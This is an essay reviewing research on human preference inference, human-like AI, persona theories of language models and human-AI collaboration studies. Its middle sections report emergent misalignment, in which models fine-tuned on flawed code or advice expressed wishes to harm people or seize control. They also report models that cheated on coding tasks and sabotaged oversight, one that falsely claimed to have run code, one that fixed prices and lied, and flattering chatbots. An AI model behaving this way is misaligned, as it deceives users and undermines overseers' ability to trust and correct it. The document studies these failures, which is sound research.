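It is a proposal, though, and the difficult figures are the ones I made easy by inventing them.

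The agreement is hypothetical, so nobody knows how often a rule departs from it, and somebody still has to decide who counts as a party to it. Levine and colleagues also accept that people who reject contractualism, such as those who ground morality in religious doctrine, may need different approximations.

### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Large language models contain some picture of how people choose, because they learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models such as GPT-4o both choose as a person would and predict people's choices, and compared the results with a large dataset of human decisions.

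The models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's choices were. That theory multiplies each outcome by its probability, so it favours an even chance of $100 over a certain $45, although many people would take the $45. But when the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences correlated highly with people's. Liu and colleagues explain that people also tend to assume others are rational, so the models match how people expect each other to behave rather than how they do behave. Both a model like this and Nadia's friends could easily make the observer's mistake about her.

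*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) complicates the result. Researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini people's age, gender, education and income and asked the models to predict those people's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the people showed, which is a different error from expecting people to maximise expected value.

What a model chooses for itself is a separate question. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models avoided risk more than people did in one task, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought it. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory describes the choices of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more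 advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational answers to questions about beliefs.

Liu and colleagues' finding is good evidence about the models of 2024, but it doesn't support a general rule that language models are too rational. Newer models need to be tested before anyone assumes they represent people the same way.

### Predicting a bias without adopting it

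To work out what Nadia wants despite her bias, a system has to predict the bias, but it doesn't need to have the same bias itself. A bakery's software should predict that she will buy cake 62% of the time, and an assistant that plans her meals should use the same prediction to keep cake out of the house.

In practice, a model can predict people's choices without adopting their biases. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports on a model trained to calculate expected values with realistic amounts and probabilities. The arithmetic contained no bias, yet the model's internal representations predicted people's choices about risk and delay better than many behavioural models. Centaur also predicts human choices well, but it does so by making the choices a person would make, so an adviser built the same way would need a further step to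 avoid passing on people's mistakes. Bini, Jin and colleagues found that telling models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

Some apparent human biases are worth adopting in AI systems. A woman who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 may be making a mistake, or she may know that she would lie awake over the loss. An investment program that overrode her refusal could leave her richer but miserable. Prospect theory can predict her refusal in either case, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

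Asking people what they want seems the natural way to learn it. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences, the wishes that choices imply, over stated ones, because stating a preference doesn't commit a person to anything. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Choices are also easy to manipulate. If a system shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the products, it may conclude that they like the products.

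Relying on what people say also has problems. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order changed people's answers, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Collecting reasons also takes much longer than collecting choices, which is partly why developers have relied so heavily on choices. Language models' statements can also differ from their actions. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes departed from its stated strategy and took more risk than usual.

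A system can reasonably act on a person's statements and choices when they agree. If they conflict, it can ask the person about the conflict, as Keswani and colleagues suggest for the hiring manager who favours elite universities. Asking Nadia when there is no cake in front of her favours what she wants when she is calmer, which is another normative assumption, though she can reject it.

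## Is human-like AI safer?

An AI system that has worked out what Nadia wants may still not help her get it. Con artists, for example, often know what their victims want. Safety also depends on what drives a system, and some researchers think human drives are the best available starting point.

"Human-like" has three meanings in this debate. A system has a human-like mechanism if it works as a human mind does, for example because something like compassion is among its basic drives. It has a human-like character if it behaves as a person with certain traits would, whatever produces the behaviour. It has a human-like appearance if it seems human to its users, perhaps because it has a name and a chatty style. A system could have a human-like mechanism without seeming human, and it could also seem human without having such a mechanism, as when a chatbot charms its users but doesn't care about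 them.

### Copying the only minds known to care

People are the only known beings with general intelligence, and they often come to care about each other. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that this makes the brain an attractive model for safe AI. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely, understand what a speaker means beyond her literal words, and cooperate. A machine that worked the same way would also be familiar, because people have long experience of human greed and carelessness and use auditors, courts and locks to guard against them.

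Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans also wage war, favour their own family, party or race, and fall for manipulation. They propose copying selectively, keeping the reliability of human perception and the capacity to cooperate while leaving out the faults. That works only if the good traits can be separated from the bad. Theory of mind, which they want to keep, helps a nurse comfort a patient but also helps a con artist choose a victim. Copying an admirable person wouldn't guarantee an admirable machine either, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. Safeguards such as courts and locks may not restrain a human-like AI, since they work on people partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else.

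The roadmap evaluates eight routes from neuroscience to safer AI. Its aims include robustness (behaving safely in unexpected conditions), specification (doing what people mean) and assurance (letting people check the system). Some routes instead involve simulating a whole mind, in the hope that the simulation will keep the mind's safe qualities.

| Route | Main aim |
|---|---|
| Model the senses in detail and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness |
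| Train models on brain activity and behaviour, and give them simulated bodies | Simulation |
| Simulate a brain from its wiring and the activity of its cells | Simulation |
| Scale up psychologists' models of reasoning | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Retrace the course of evolution in training | Specification |
| Work out what the brain rewards and penalises as it learns | Specification |
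| Use neuroscientists' methods to examine AI systems | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues describe many of these proposals as embryonic. They expect detailed brain simulation to take many years and to use computing power very inefficiently. Simpler models are more practical, but they might leave out whatever makes people safe, which nobody can yet identify.

Since 2024, Muttenthaler and colleagues have retrained vision models on human judgements, and the retrained models handled difficult photographs better. This supports the idea that human data can make AI more robust, though the data recorded people's choices rather than their brain activity. But robust vision does not affect whose interests a system serves, and it would also make a missile more effective.

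### Drives that a programmer could write down

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years studying what the brain rewards. He divides the brain into two systems, in an account that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a "remarkable synthesis". The learning system, which includes the cortex and makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain, learns its contents from scratch during life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and acts like the reward function in reinforcement learning, making pain bad and eating when hungry good.

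In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and built a machine that works the same way. The machine pursues its reward ruthlessly, and the programmers ask him what reward function they should write instead. He starts from four rewards that he thinks shape human social life. Each depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

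| | Any feelings the other person has | The other person's feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their pleasure and dislike their suffering | Approval Reward: you enjoy their liking or admiring you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy annoying them |

Byrnes would leave out the two rewards involving enemies. Sympathy Reward alone would also be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward counteracts this tendency. In people, he argues, it develops into pride, a self-image, and respect for social norms and other people's wishes.

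He doesn't claim that the two remaining rewards would make an AI safe. One difficulty is deciding whom the AI should care about. People recognise each other by innate cues such as faces, voices and touch. A machine without suitable cues might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it wasted resources on them.

Another difficulty is that shame may not keep a powerful AI honest. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, or brainwash people into admiring it. But people sometimes behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving. If an AI's pride worked like that, it might last without supervision. Byrnes went back and forth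 on this for a long time. He also worries that a desire for particular outcomes would eventually crowd out a desire to be honest and helpful.

Programmers would still have to turn these rewards into code, and the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine that hadn't grown up in a human body and culture. In the comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes writes that he has "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", though he has no proof that it can't.

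The brain circuit behind his account is itself a hypothesis. In what may be the closest AI experiment, simulated agents with bodily needs helped each other only after researchers linked their internal states, a link that resembles Sympathy Reward. Those agents were far too simple to deceive anyone, so the experiment can't show whether sympathy would survive in a machine capable of deception.

### Bad code and bad character

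Today's language models weren't built on Byrnes's plan, so experiments on them mostly concern character. In the most surprising of these, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

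A control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it. Models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, which depended on what the code meant in the context of the request.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generating questions and answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area, they trained one model on correct answers, one on obviously wrong answers and one on subtly wrong answers. They then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical replies.

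Training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain it.

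Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, although the training only scored its answers and gave it no bad examples to copy. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that scores alone were enough because the model already had a representation of bad behaviour.

The results were less dramatic under more realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Training on flawed text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Further training on only 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

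### Characters learned from text

Anthropic's researchers explain emergent misalignment with a broader hypothesis. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this hypothesis but does not claim to have originated it. On this account, a language model has to represent the people in a text to predict it well, as a novelist must understand her characters. The model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

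On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If training works roughly like Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

As an invented example, suppose the model starts by giving a 98% probability to an honest programmer and 2% to a saboteur. An honest programmer leaves a security flaw in 1% of answers and a saboteur in 50%. One flawed answer then raises the probability of the saboteur from 2% to about 51%. If the user had asked for the flaw, the probability would have stayed at 2%, because both characters would have supplied it. Marks and colleagues think it probably goes too far to treat all fine-tuning as this kind of updating.

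The best evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks this activity into patterns, called features, and looked for those that became stronger after the harmful training. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of them, called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

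Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found such features in four open-weight models. The features could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and a search for their sources in a million web documents repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

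Some of the behavioural evidence is odder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic had no obvious reason to train it to pursue that goal.

### How much the character explains

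Other researchers doubt that a change of character fully explains emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while making it preserve its original answers to questionnaires in many roles. If the Assistant still became malicious, a change of character could happen without that damage.

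*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a persona account but notes that two rival theories don't involve personas. It also criticises one well-known character account for relying only on correlational evidence. The experiments that strengthened and suppressed features avoid that weakness.

The bad behaviour also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This doesn't refute the character hypothesis, because a model playing a villain may behave worse on some subjects than others. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the hypothesis doesn't predict how consistent the new character will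 be.

Marks and colleagues discuss several cases that seem not to fit their hypothesis. Some models with advanced mathematical ability have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests. They suggest that the model is trying to portray a sensible character and failing, as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might fail to portray a character who does. That may be right, but the hypothesis is hard to refute because any unhuman behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal.

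The Assistant's preferences can affect even the text a model writes as the user. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message instead of replying to it. The message promised a pleasant task if a coin landed on heads and a harmful one if it landed on tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, its predecessor from before the Assistant training usually gave the two about equal odds.

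A system's safety depends partly on whether it could do harm that no character it simulates intends. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. If it switched, Bob would be answering honestly, but the system would still be deceiving its user, and an inspector looking for a dishonest character would find none.

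There is good evidence that patterns associated with characters cause some misaligned behaviour. The evidence is much weaker that understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything the system does, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure about this.

If character explains most dangerous behaviour, inspectors will have some idea what to look for. Marks and colleagues expect ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than unfamiliar motives. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control character traits, which inspectors might be able to monitor. But familiar motives can still lead to harm. When told to maximise a business's profits in a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

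An ideal assistant would also need some traits that few people have, such as comfort with being switched off or working alongside many copies of itself. Marks and colleagues want to write stories about AI characters with these traits and include them in training. Their account therefore supports using human-like character to understand and shape models, but not to fully specify how models should behave.

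### When a resemblance misleads

People use what they know about other people to decide when to trust them. A colleague who says she ran a test probably did, but OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, which didn't exist. Someone who can do advanced mathematics rarely needs help comparing 9.11 with 9.9, so a user who judges a model by human standards may not check that step. If a model seems more human, users could be more likely to believe its false claims and to skip checks like this.

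In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the separate question of whether people trust more human-like AI more. The 2,400 participants, in six countries, chatted in their own language with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, and knew it was an AI. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and sociability. The more human design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. The more sociable version was warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

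People rated the version with both sets of features about 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the version with neither. They also engaged with it more. In a game with real rewards, participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same number to both versions, and the researchers could rule out all but a small average effect.

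Some results varied by country. Brazilians reported more trust in a human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when it had the human-like design without the warmth. With about 100 people in each group in each country, these differences are only suggestive. When each country was analyzed separately, only Brazil, Germany and the United States showed a clear increase in how human the most human-like version seemed.

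Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the human features failed to raise trust because they didn't make the chatbot seem more competent. Their result is good evidence that a name and a friendly manner don't automatically make people trust AI, but it doesn't show that human-like AI is safe to rely on. The conversations lasted about four minutes and carried little risk, and people might react differently to a warm voice giving medical advice. Even the least human version wrote fluent sentences, so the experiment measured the effect of adding human features to a chatbot that already talked like a person.

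Fluent writing may be the feature that most makes an AI seem human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varied an AI agent's name, photograph and writing style, and found that style had the largest effect on how human it seemed. The combined effect of all three was small, accounting for under 2% of the variation in people's ratings. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) found that people's trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot, and partly credits the chatbot's human-like qualities. But it compared trust before and after use, so trust may have risen because people found the chatbot competent.

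### Should AI avoid seeming conscious?

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI thinks the greater danger is that people will believe AI systems are conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he predicts that within two or three years developers will be able to build a system that convincingly claims to have experiences, by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, apparent desires and freedom to act. He says there is no evidence that current models are conscious. He worries that people will become dependent on such systems, lose touch with reality and campaign for AI rights at the expense of people and animals.

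He wants companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI and never claims to suffer or feel jealous. It might also include deliberate interruptions, perhaps required by law, that remind users of its limits. His argument is about how AI appears, and he is still happy for it to have a personality and be a supportive companion.

Suleyman also says that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it. Observations by Marks and colleagues make that doubtful. They know of nothing in Claude models' training that would directly reward expressing emotions, yet the models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy at solving hard problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did. If models pick up emotional language from human writing, developers may have to work to remove it.

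Stopping a chatbot from claiming human characteristics may not change what users believe. In an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed the chatbot not to make such claims, and 75% of participants still rated it as at least somewhat conscious. But when participants described in their own words what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They were more likely to mention the flow of the conversation or the speed of its replies. People may therefore tick "conscious" on a questionnaire without holding the kind of belief that would lead them to campaign for AI rights.

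Making a model appear safe may also conflict with giving it a safe character. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to deny having feelings, it may learn to simulate an Assistant that has feelings and lies about them. A character that lies about one thing may lie about others. As an alternative, they mention a stock reply that the question is unsettled and that developers trained the model to say so. Researchers could test the warning by training one copy of a model to deny having feelings and another to give the stock reply, then comparing their honesty on unrelated subjects.

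## Judging people and AI systems together

Tests of a model's honesty or character cover only the model, but much of the good or harm it does depends on what people do with its answers. In their review, Mao and colleagues suggest assessing people and models together. They call this "cognitive co-evaluation" in the abstract but "Cognitive Co-evolution" in the matching passage of the body. In that passage they write that ethics must cover human flourishing as AI increasingly influences how people think, but they give no procedure. In *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the review, call for "collaboration between human and artificial cognitive agents", which is consistent with either term.

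Co-evaluation suggests scoring people and AI systems on the same task by the same criteria, while co-evolution suggests following both over time to see how each changes the other. Researchers have done some of each, mostly without using either term.

### When a pair beats its better member

Many experiments have scored people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used a standardised difference:

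g = (pair's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Pairs of a person and an AI system scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever member of the pair did better alone. So an AI system can help the person using it even when the pair does worse than the system would by itself.

| Experiments | Pair compared with its better member (g) |
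|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The person did better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and choices is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with a study by Cabrera and colleagues. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

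A rough calculation shows how hard the hotel task was for the pair. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, then

share of reviews on which they disagree = (0.73 × 0.45) + (0.27 × 0.55) ≈ 48%

The AI would be right in about seven out of ten of those disagreements. A person who always deferred to the AI would match its score, and to beat it she would have to resolve more than seven in ten correctly. The pair's actual score implies that people resolved about six in ten correctly, assuming they kept the answers on which they agreed with the AI. Different strengths are therefore of little use unless somebody can tell who is right. Cleotilde Gonzalez and Tailia Malloy call having different strengths complementary intelligence in the special issue described in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*

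Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants rarely had a chance to learn from their mistakes. They re-examined the meta-analysis's 74 papers and found that a typical study gave people about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

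Human-AI pairs did worse than their better member when people received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). They tended to do better than that member when people received both (g = +0.30), but this estimate is based on only 24 results and its plausible range includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gain. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

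The idea makes sense, because an explanation is hard to use without knowing how often explanations like it have been wrong. It also means that short experiments may underestimate how well people do when they work with an AI system for months and see how their cases turn out. But the AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, and the pattern in the table still holds, losses from pairing could become more common.

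### How a small bias grows

Scores for a person and an AI system working together don't show whether the collaboration has changed how the person judges alone. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested for such changes in experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled new groups of faces "more sad" 65% of the time.

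After training on correct answers, the network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. The amplification came from inconsistency in people's answers, which were right only 63% of the time. To confirm this, the researchers trained the network on answers that were random except that 53% of them were "more sad". These answers carried no information about the faces, so the best strategy was always to answer "more sad", which would be right 53% of the time instead of 50%. The network did this for every group. When the researchers instead took correct answers and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3%.

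New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw their partner's answer and could then change their own. The table shows how often they chose "more sad" before seeing their partner's answer to that group, so a rise means that the partner's earlier answers had influenced them. Each row covers about 50 people.

| Real partner | What participants were told | First block of trials | Last block of trials |
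|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Another person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Another person | Another person | No significant rise (51.5% on average) | |

People who knew their partner was an AI picked up much of its bias, while people who knew their partner was human did not become significantly more biased. When the label was wrong, in either direction, participants still became more biased, but less than those who knew their partner was an AI. The first and last rows don't compare equal biases, because the AI's answers were more biased than the human partners', which were "more sad" about 55% of the time. But the label also mattered, since participants switched to a disagreeing human partner's answer 11% of the time, and 32% of the time if they thought the partner was an AI.

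A second task shows that the influence can also improve people's judgement. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, with help from simple programs. A program that overestimated by about 25 points shifted people's own estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot found that the two programs had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users whether an AI system has changed their judgement is therefore a poor way to find out.

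The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. After looking at such pictures, participants became more likely to pick a White man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who looked at abstract patterns instead did not.

These experiments are strong tests of whether people absorb an AI system's bias, because participants answered before they saw the system's answer and the researchers varied both the partner and its label. They are weaker evidence about whether people and AI systems keep amplifying each other's bias over time. The faces experiment went from people to a network and back only once, and nobody trained a second network on the more biased answers. The sessions were also short, and a doctor who has read faces for 20 years may be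 harder to sway than someone judging them for half a second in an online task.

Changes in how people treat each other may matter more than changes in how they judge faces. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of chatbots and mental health, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026) of AI systems that flatter their users. Flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair it, but made them trust and prefer the system more. A company that judged the system by user ratings would therefore conclude that it was improving.

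### When both sides adapt

Most alignment methods adjust the AI and treat the person as fixed. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose that the two should adapt to each other, within limits. Their training method penalises changes in the person's behaviour beyond a set allowance:

penalty = λ × max(0, change in the person's behaviour − allowed change)

A matching term limits the AI. The weight λ rises during training if the change exceeds the allowance and falls if it doesn't.

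The main experiment used a navigation game on a grid of 64 squares. The AI moved but saw only the nine squares around it, while its partner saw the whole map and sent short codes such as "N" or "3". Teams in which both sides adapted reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

However, no people took part in this game. The "human" partner was a program that sometimes revised its codes and occasionally sent the wrong one. In the comparison teams, this program could not adapt, whereas real users learn how to talk to a machine even when nobody designs for it. Those teams also lacked other parts of the method, including an instructor that offered guidance, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from mutual adaptation. In further runs that varied the method's settings, the best success rate was only 15.6%, which makes the main result hard to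 rely on. Li and Song acknowledge that their method needs testing with people and raises ethical questions about AI shaping human behaviour.

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, gives a reason to limit this kind of convergence. He argues that people who see the world differently detect different errors, and that AI should help them understand each other without bringing them to agreement. The argument is theoretical, but the radiologist example supports part of it, because more errors went undetected when the radiologist and the AI system tended to make the same mistakes. A person and an AI system that adapt to each other could therefore communicate better but catch fewer mistakes.

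### Testing a triage aid

An invented medical example shows how researchers could combine common criteria with tracking change over time. Suppose a hospital wants to give its emergency clinicians an AI aid for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The aid recommends a category for each new patient. The hospital tests the clinicians alone, the aid alone and the two together. After the clinicians have used the aid for six months, it tests them again without it. Each test uses 1,000 recorded cases of similar difficulty, including 200 patients who turned out to need urgent care.

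| Who decides | Urgent patients missed, under 65 (of 100) | Urgent patients missed, 65 and over (of 100) | Other patients marked urgent (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone, before | 14 | 16 | 120 |
| Aid alone | 6 | 18 | 80 |
| Clinicians with the aid | 8 | 18 | 90 |
| Clinicians alone, after six months | 15 | 23 | 120 |

With the aid, clinicians miss 26 urgent patients instead of 30 and raise fewer false alarms, so the aid makes them more accurate. But the aid alone misses only 24. On these measures, clinicians using the aid do slightly worse than the aid alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues' results would lead the hospital to expect when the AI performs better alone than people do.

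Splitting the results by age shows a bias that isn't visible in the totals. The aid is much better with younger patients but slightly worse with older ones, perhaps because older patients' symptoms are often vaguer. Introducing it would help patients on average but leave older patients a little worse off. A real study would need far more patients, because a difference of two in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

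Only the last row is relevant to dependence. After six months, the clinicians miss 38 urgent patients without the aid, eight more than before. If they had simply lost practice, they would probably have got worse with both age groups. Seven of the eight extra misses are older patients, which suggests that the clinicians have picked up the aid's blind spot, as participants did in the faces experiment. To rule out other causes, such as staff shortages, the hospital would need to test clinicians who had worked the same six months without the aid. It would then have to decide how much the loss matters, which depends partly on how often the aid will be unavailable.

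The hospital should define "urgent" by what later happened to each patient, not by what other clinicians would have decided. Clinicians' past decisions are both inconsistent and biased, the combination that made the neural network's bias grow. The hospital should also tell clinicians these outcomes during the six months, since feedback may help them learn when to trust the aid.

Assigning responsibility requires records of individual decisions. Suppose a clinician marks an older man as urgent, then changes her answer after seeing that the aid disagrees, and the man has a heart attack in the waiting room. If the system records her answer before and after she sees the recommendation, investigators can tell that she was right at first. They would still need to know whether the hospital had told her about the aid's results for older patients, whether she had time to question the recommendation,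 and whether managers criticised staff who overruled the aid. If the hospital had seen those results and kept them from her, it would bear much of the responsibility.

### Objections to common criteria and mutual adaptation

Scoring clinicians and software in the same table may encourage people to treat the software as a moral agent, which can have duties and deserve blame. Cambria and colleagues already use one noun for both when they write of "human and artificial cognitive agents". If managers said that "the AI missed him", perhaps nobody would ask who had bought it, tested it or told staff to follow it.

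People and AI systems can be judged by the same measure of results without having the same duties. A thermometer can detect a fever more accurately than a nurse's hand, but it has no duty of care. Similarly, accuracy and bias can be measured for both the clinicians and the triage aid, with responsibility assigned only to people and institutions. The comparison could also be unfair to the clinicians, because the table leaves out things they do that the aid can't, such as calming a frightened patient or noticing that someone in the waiting room has turned pale. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise note that their results cover only the kinds of performance that researchers chose to measure.

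One worry about mutual adaptation is that people will end up changing how they work to suit the machine. A clinician might learn to describe symptoms in phrases that an AI aid handles well and stop recording details that it ignores. The pair would become faster and agree more often, and would probably score better on Li and Song's measures of adaptation and shared codes. But the next doctor might need the details she no longer records.

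Limiting how much people change doesn't solve this, because the size of a change doesn't show whether it is an improvement. The accurate and biased programs in the dots experiment influenced people equally, so a limit strict enough to block the harm would have blocked the benefit too. A clinician who learns from a good aid to recognise an unusual heart attack has improved. The hospital can distinguish that from harmful adaptation by testing her without the aid and comparing her decisions with her patients' outcomes, not with the aid's output.
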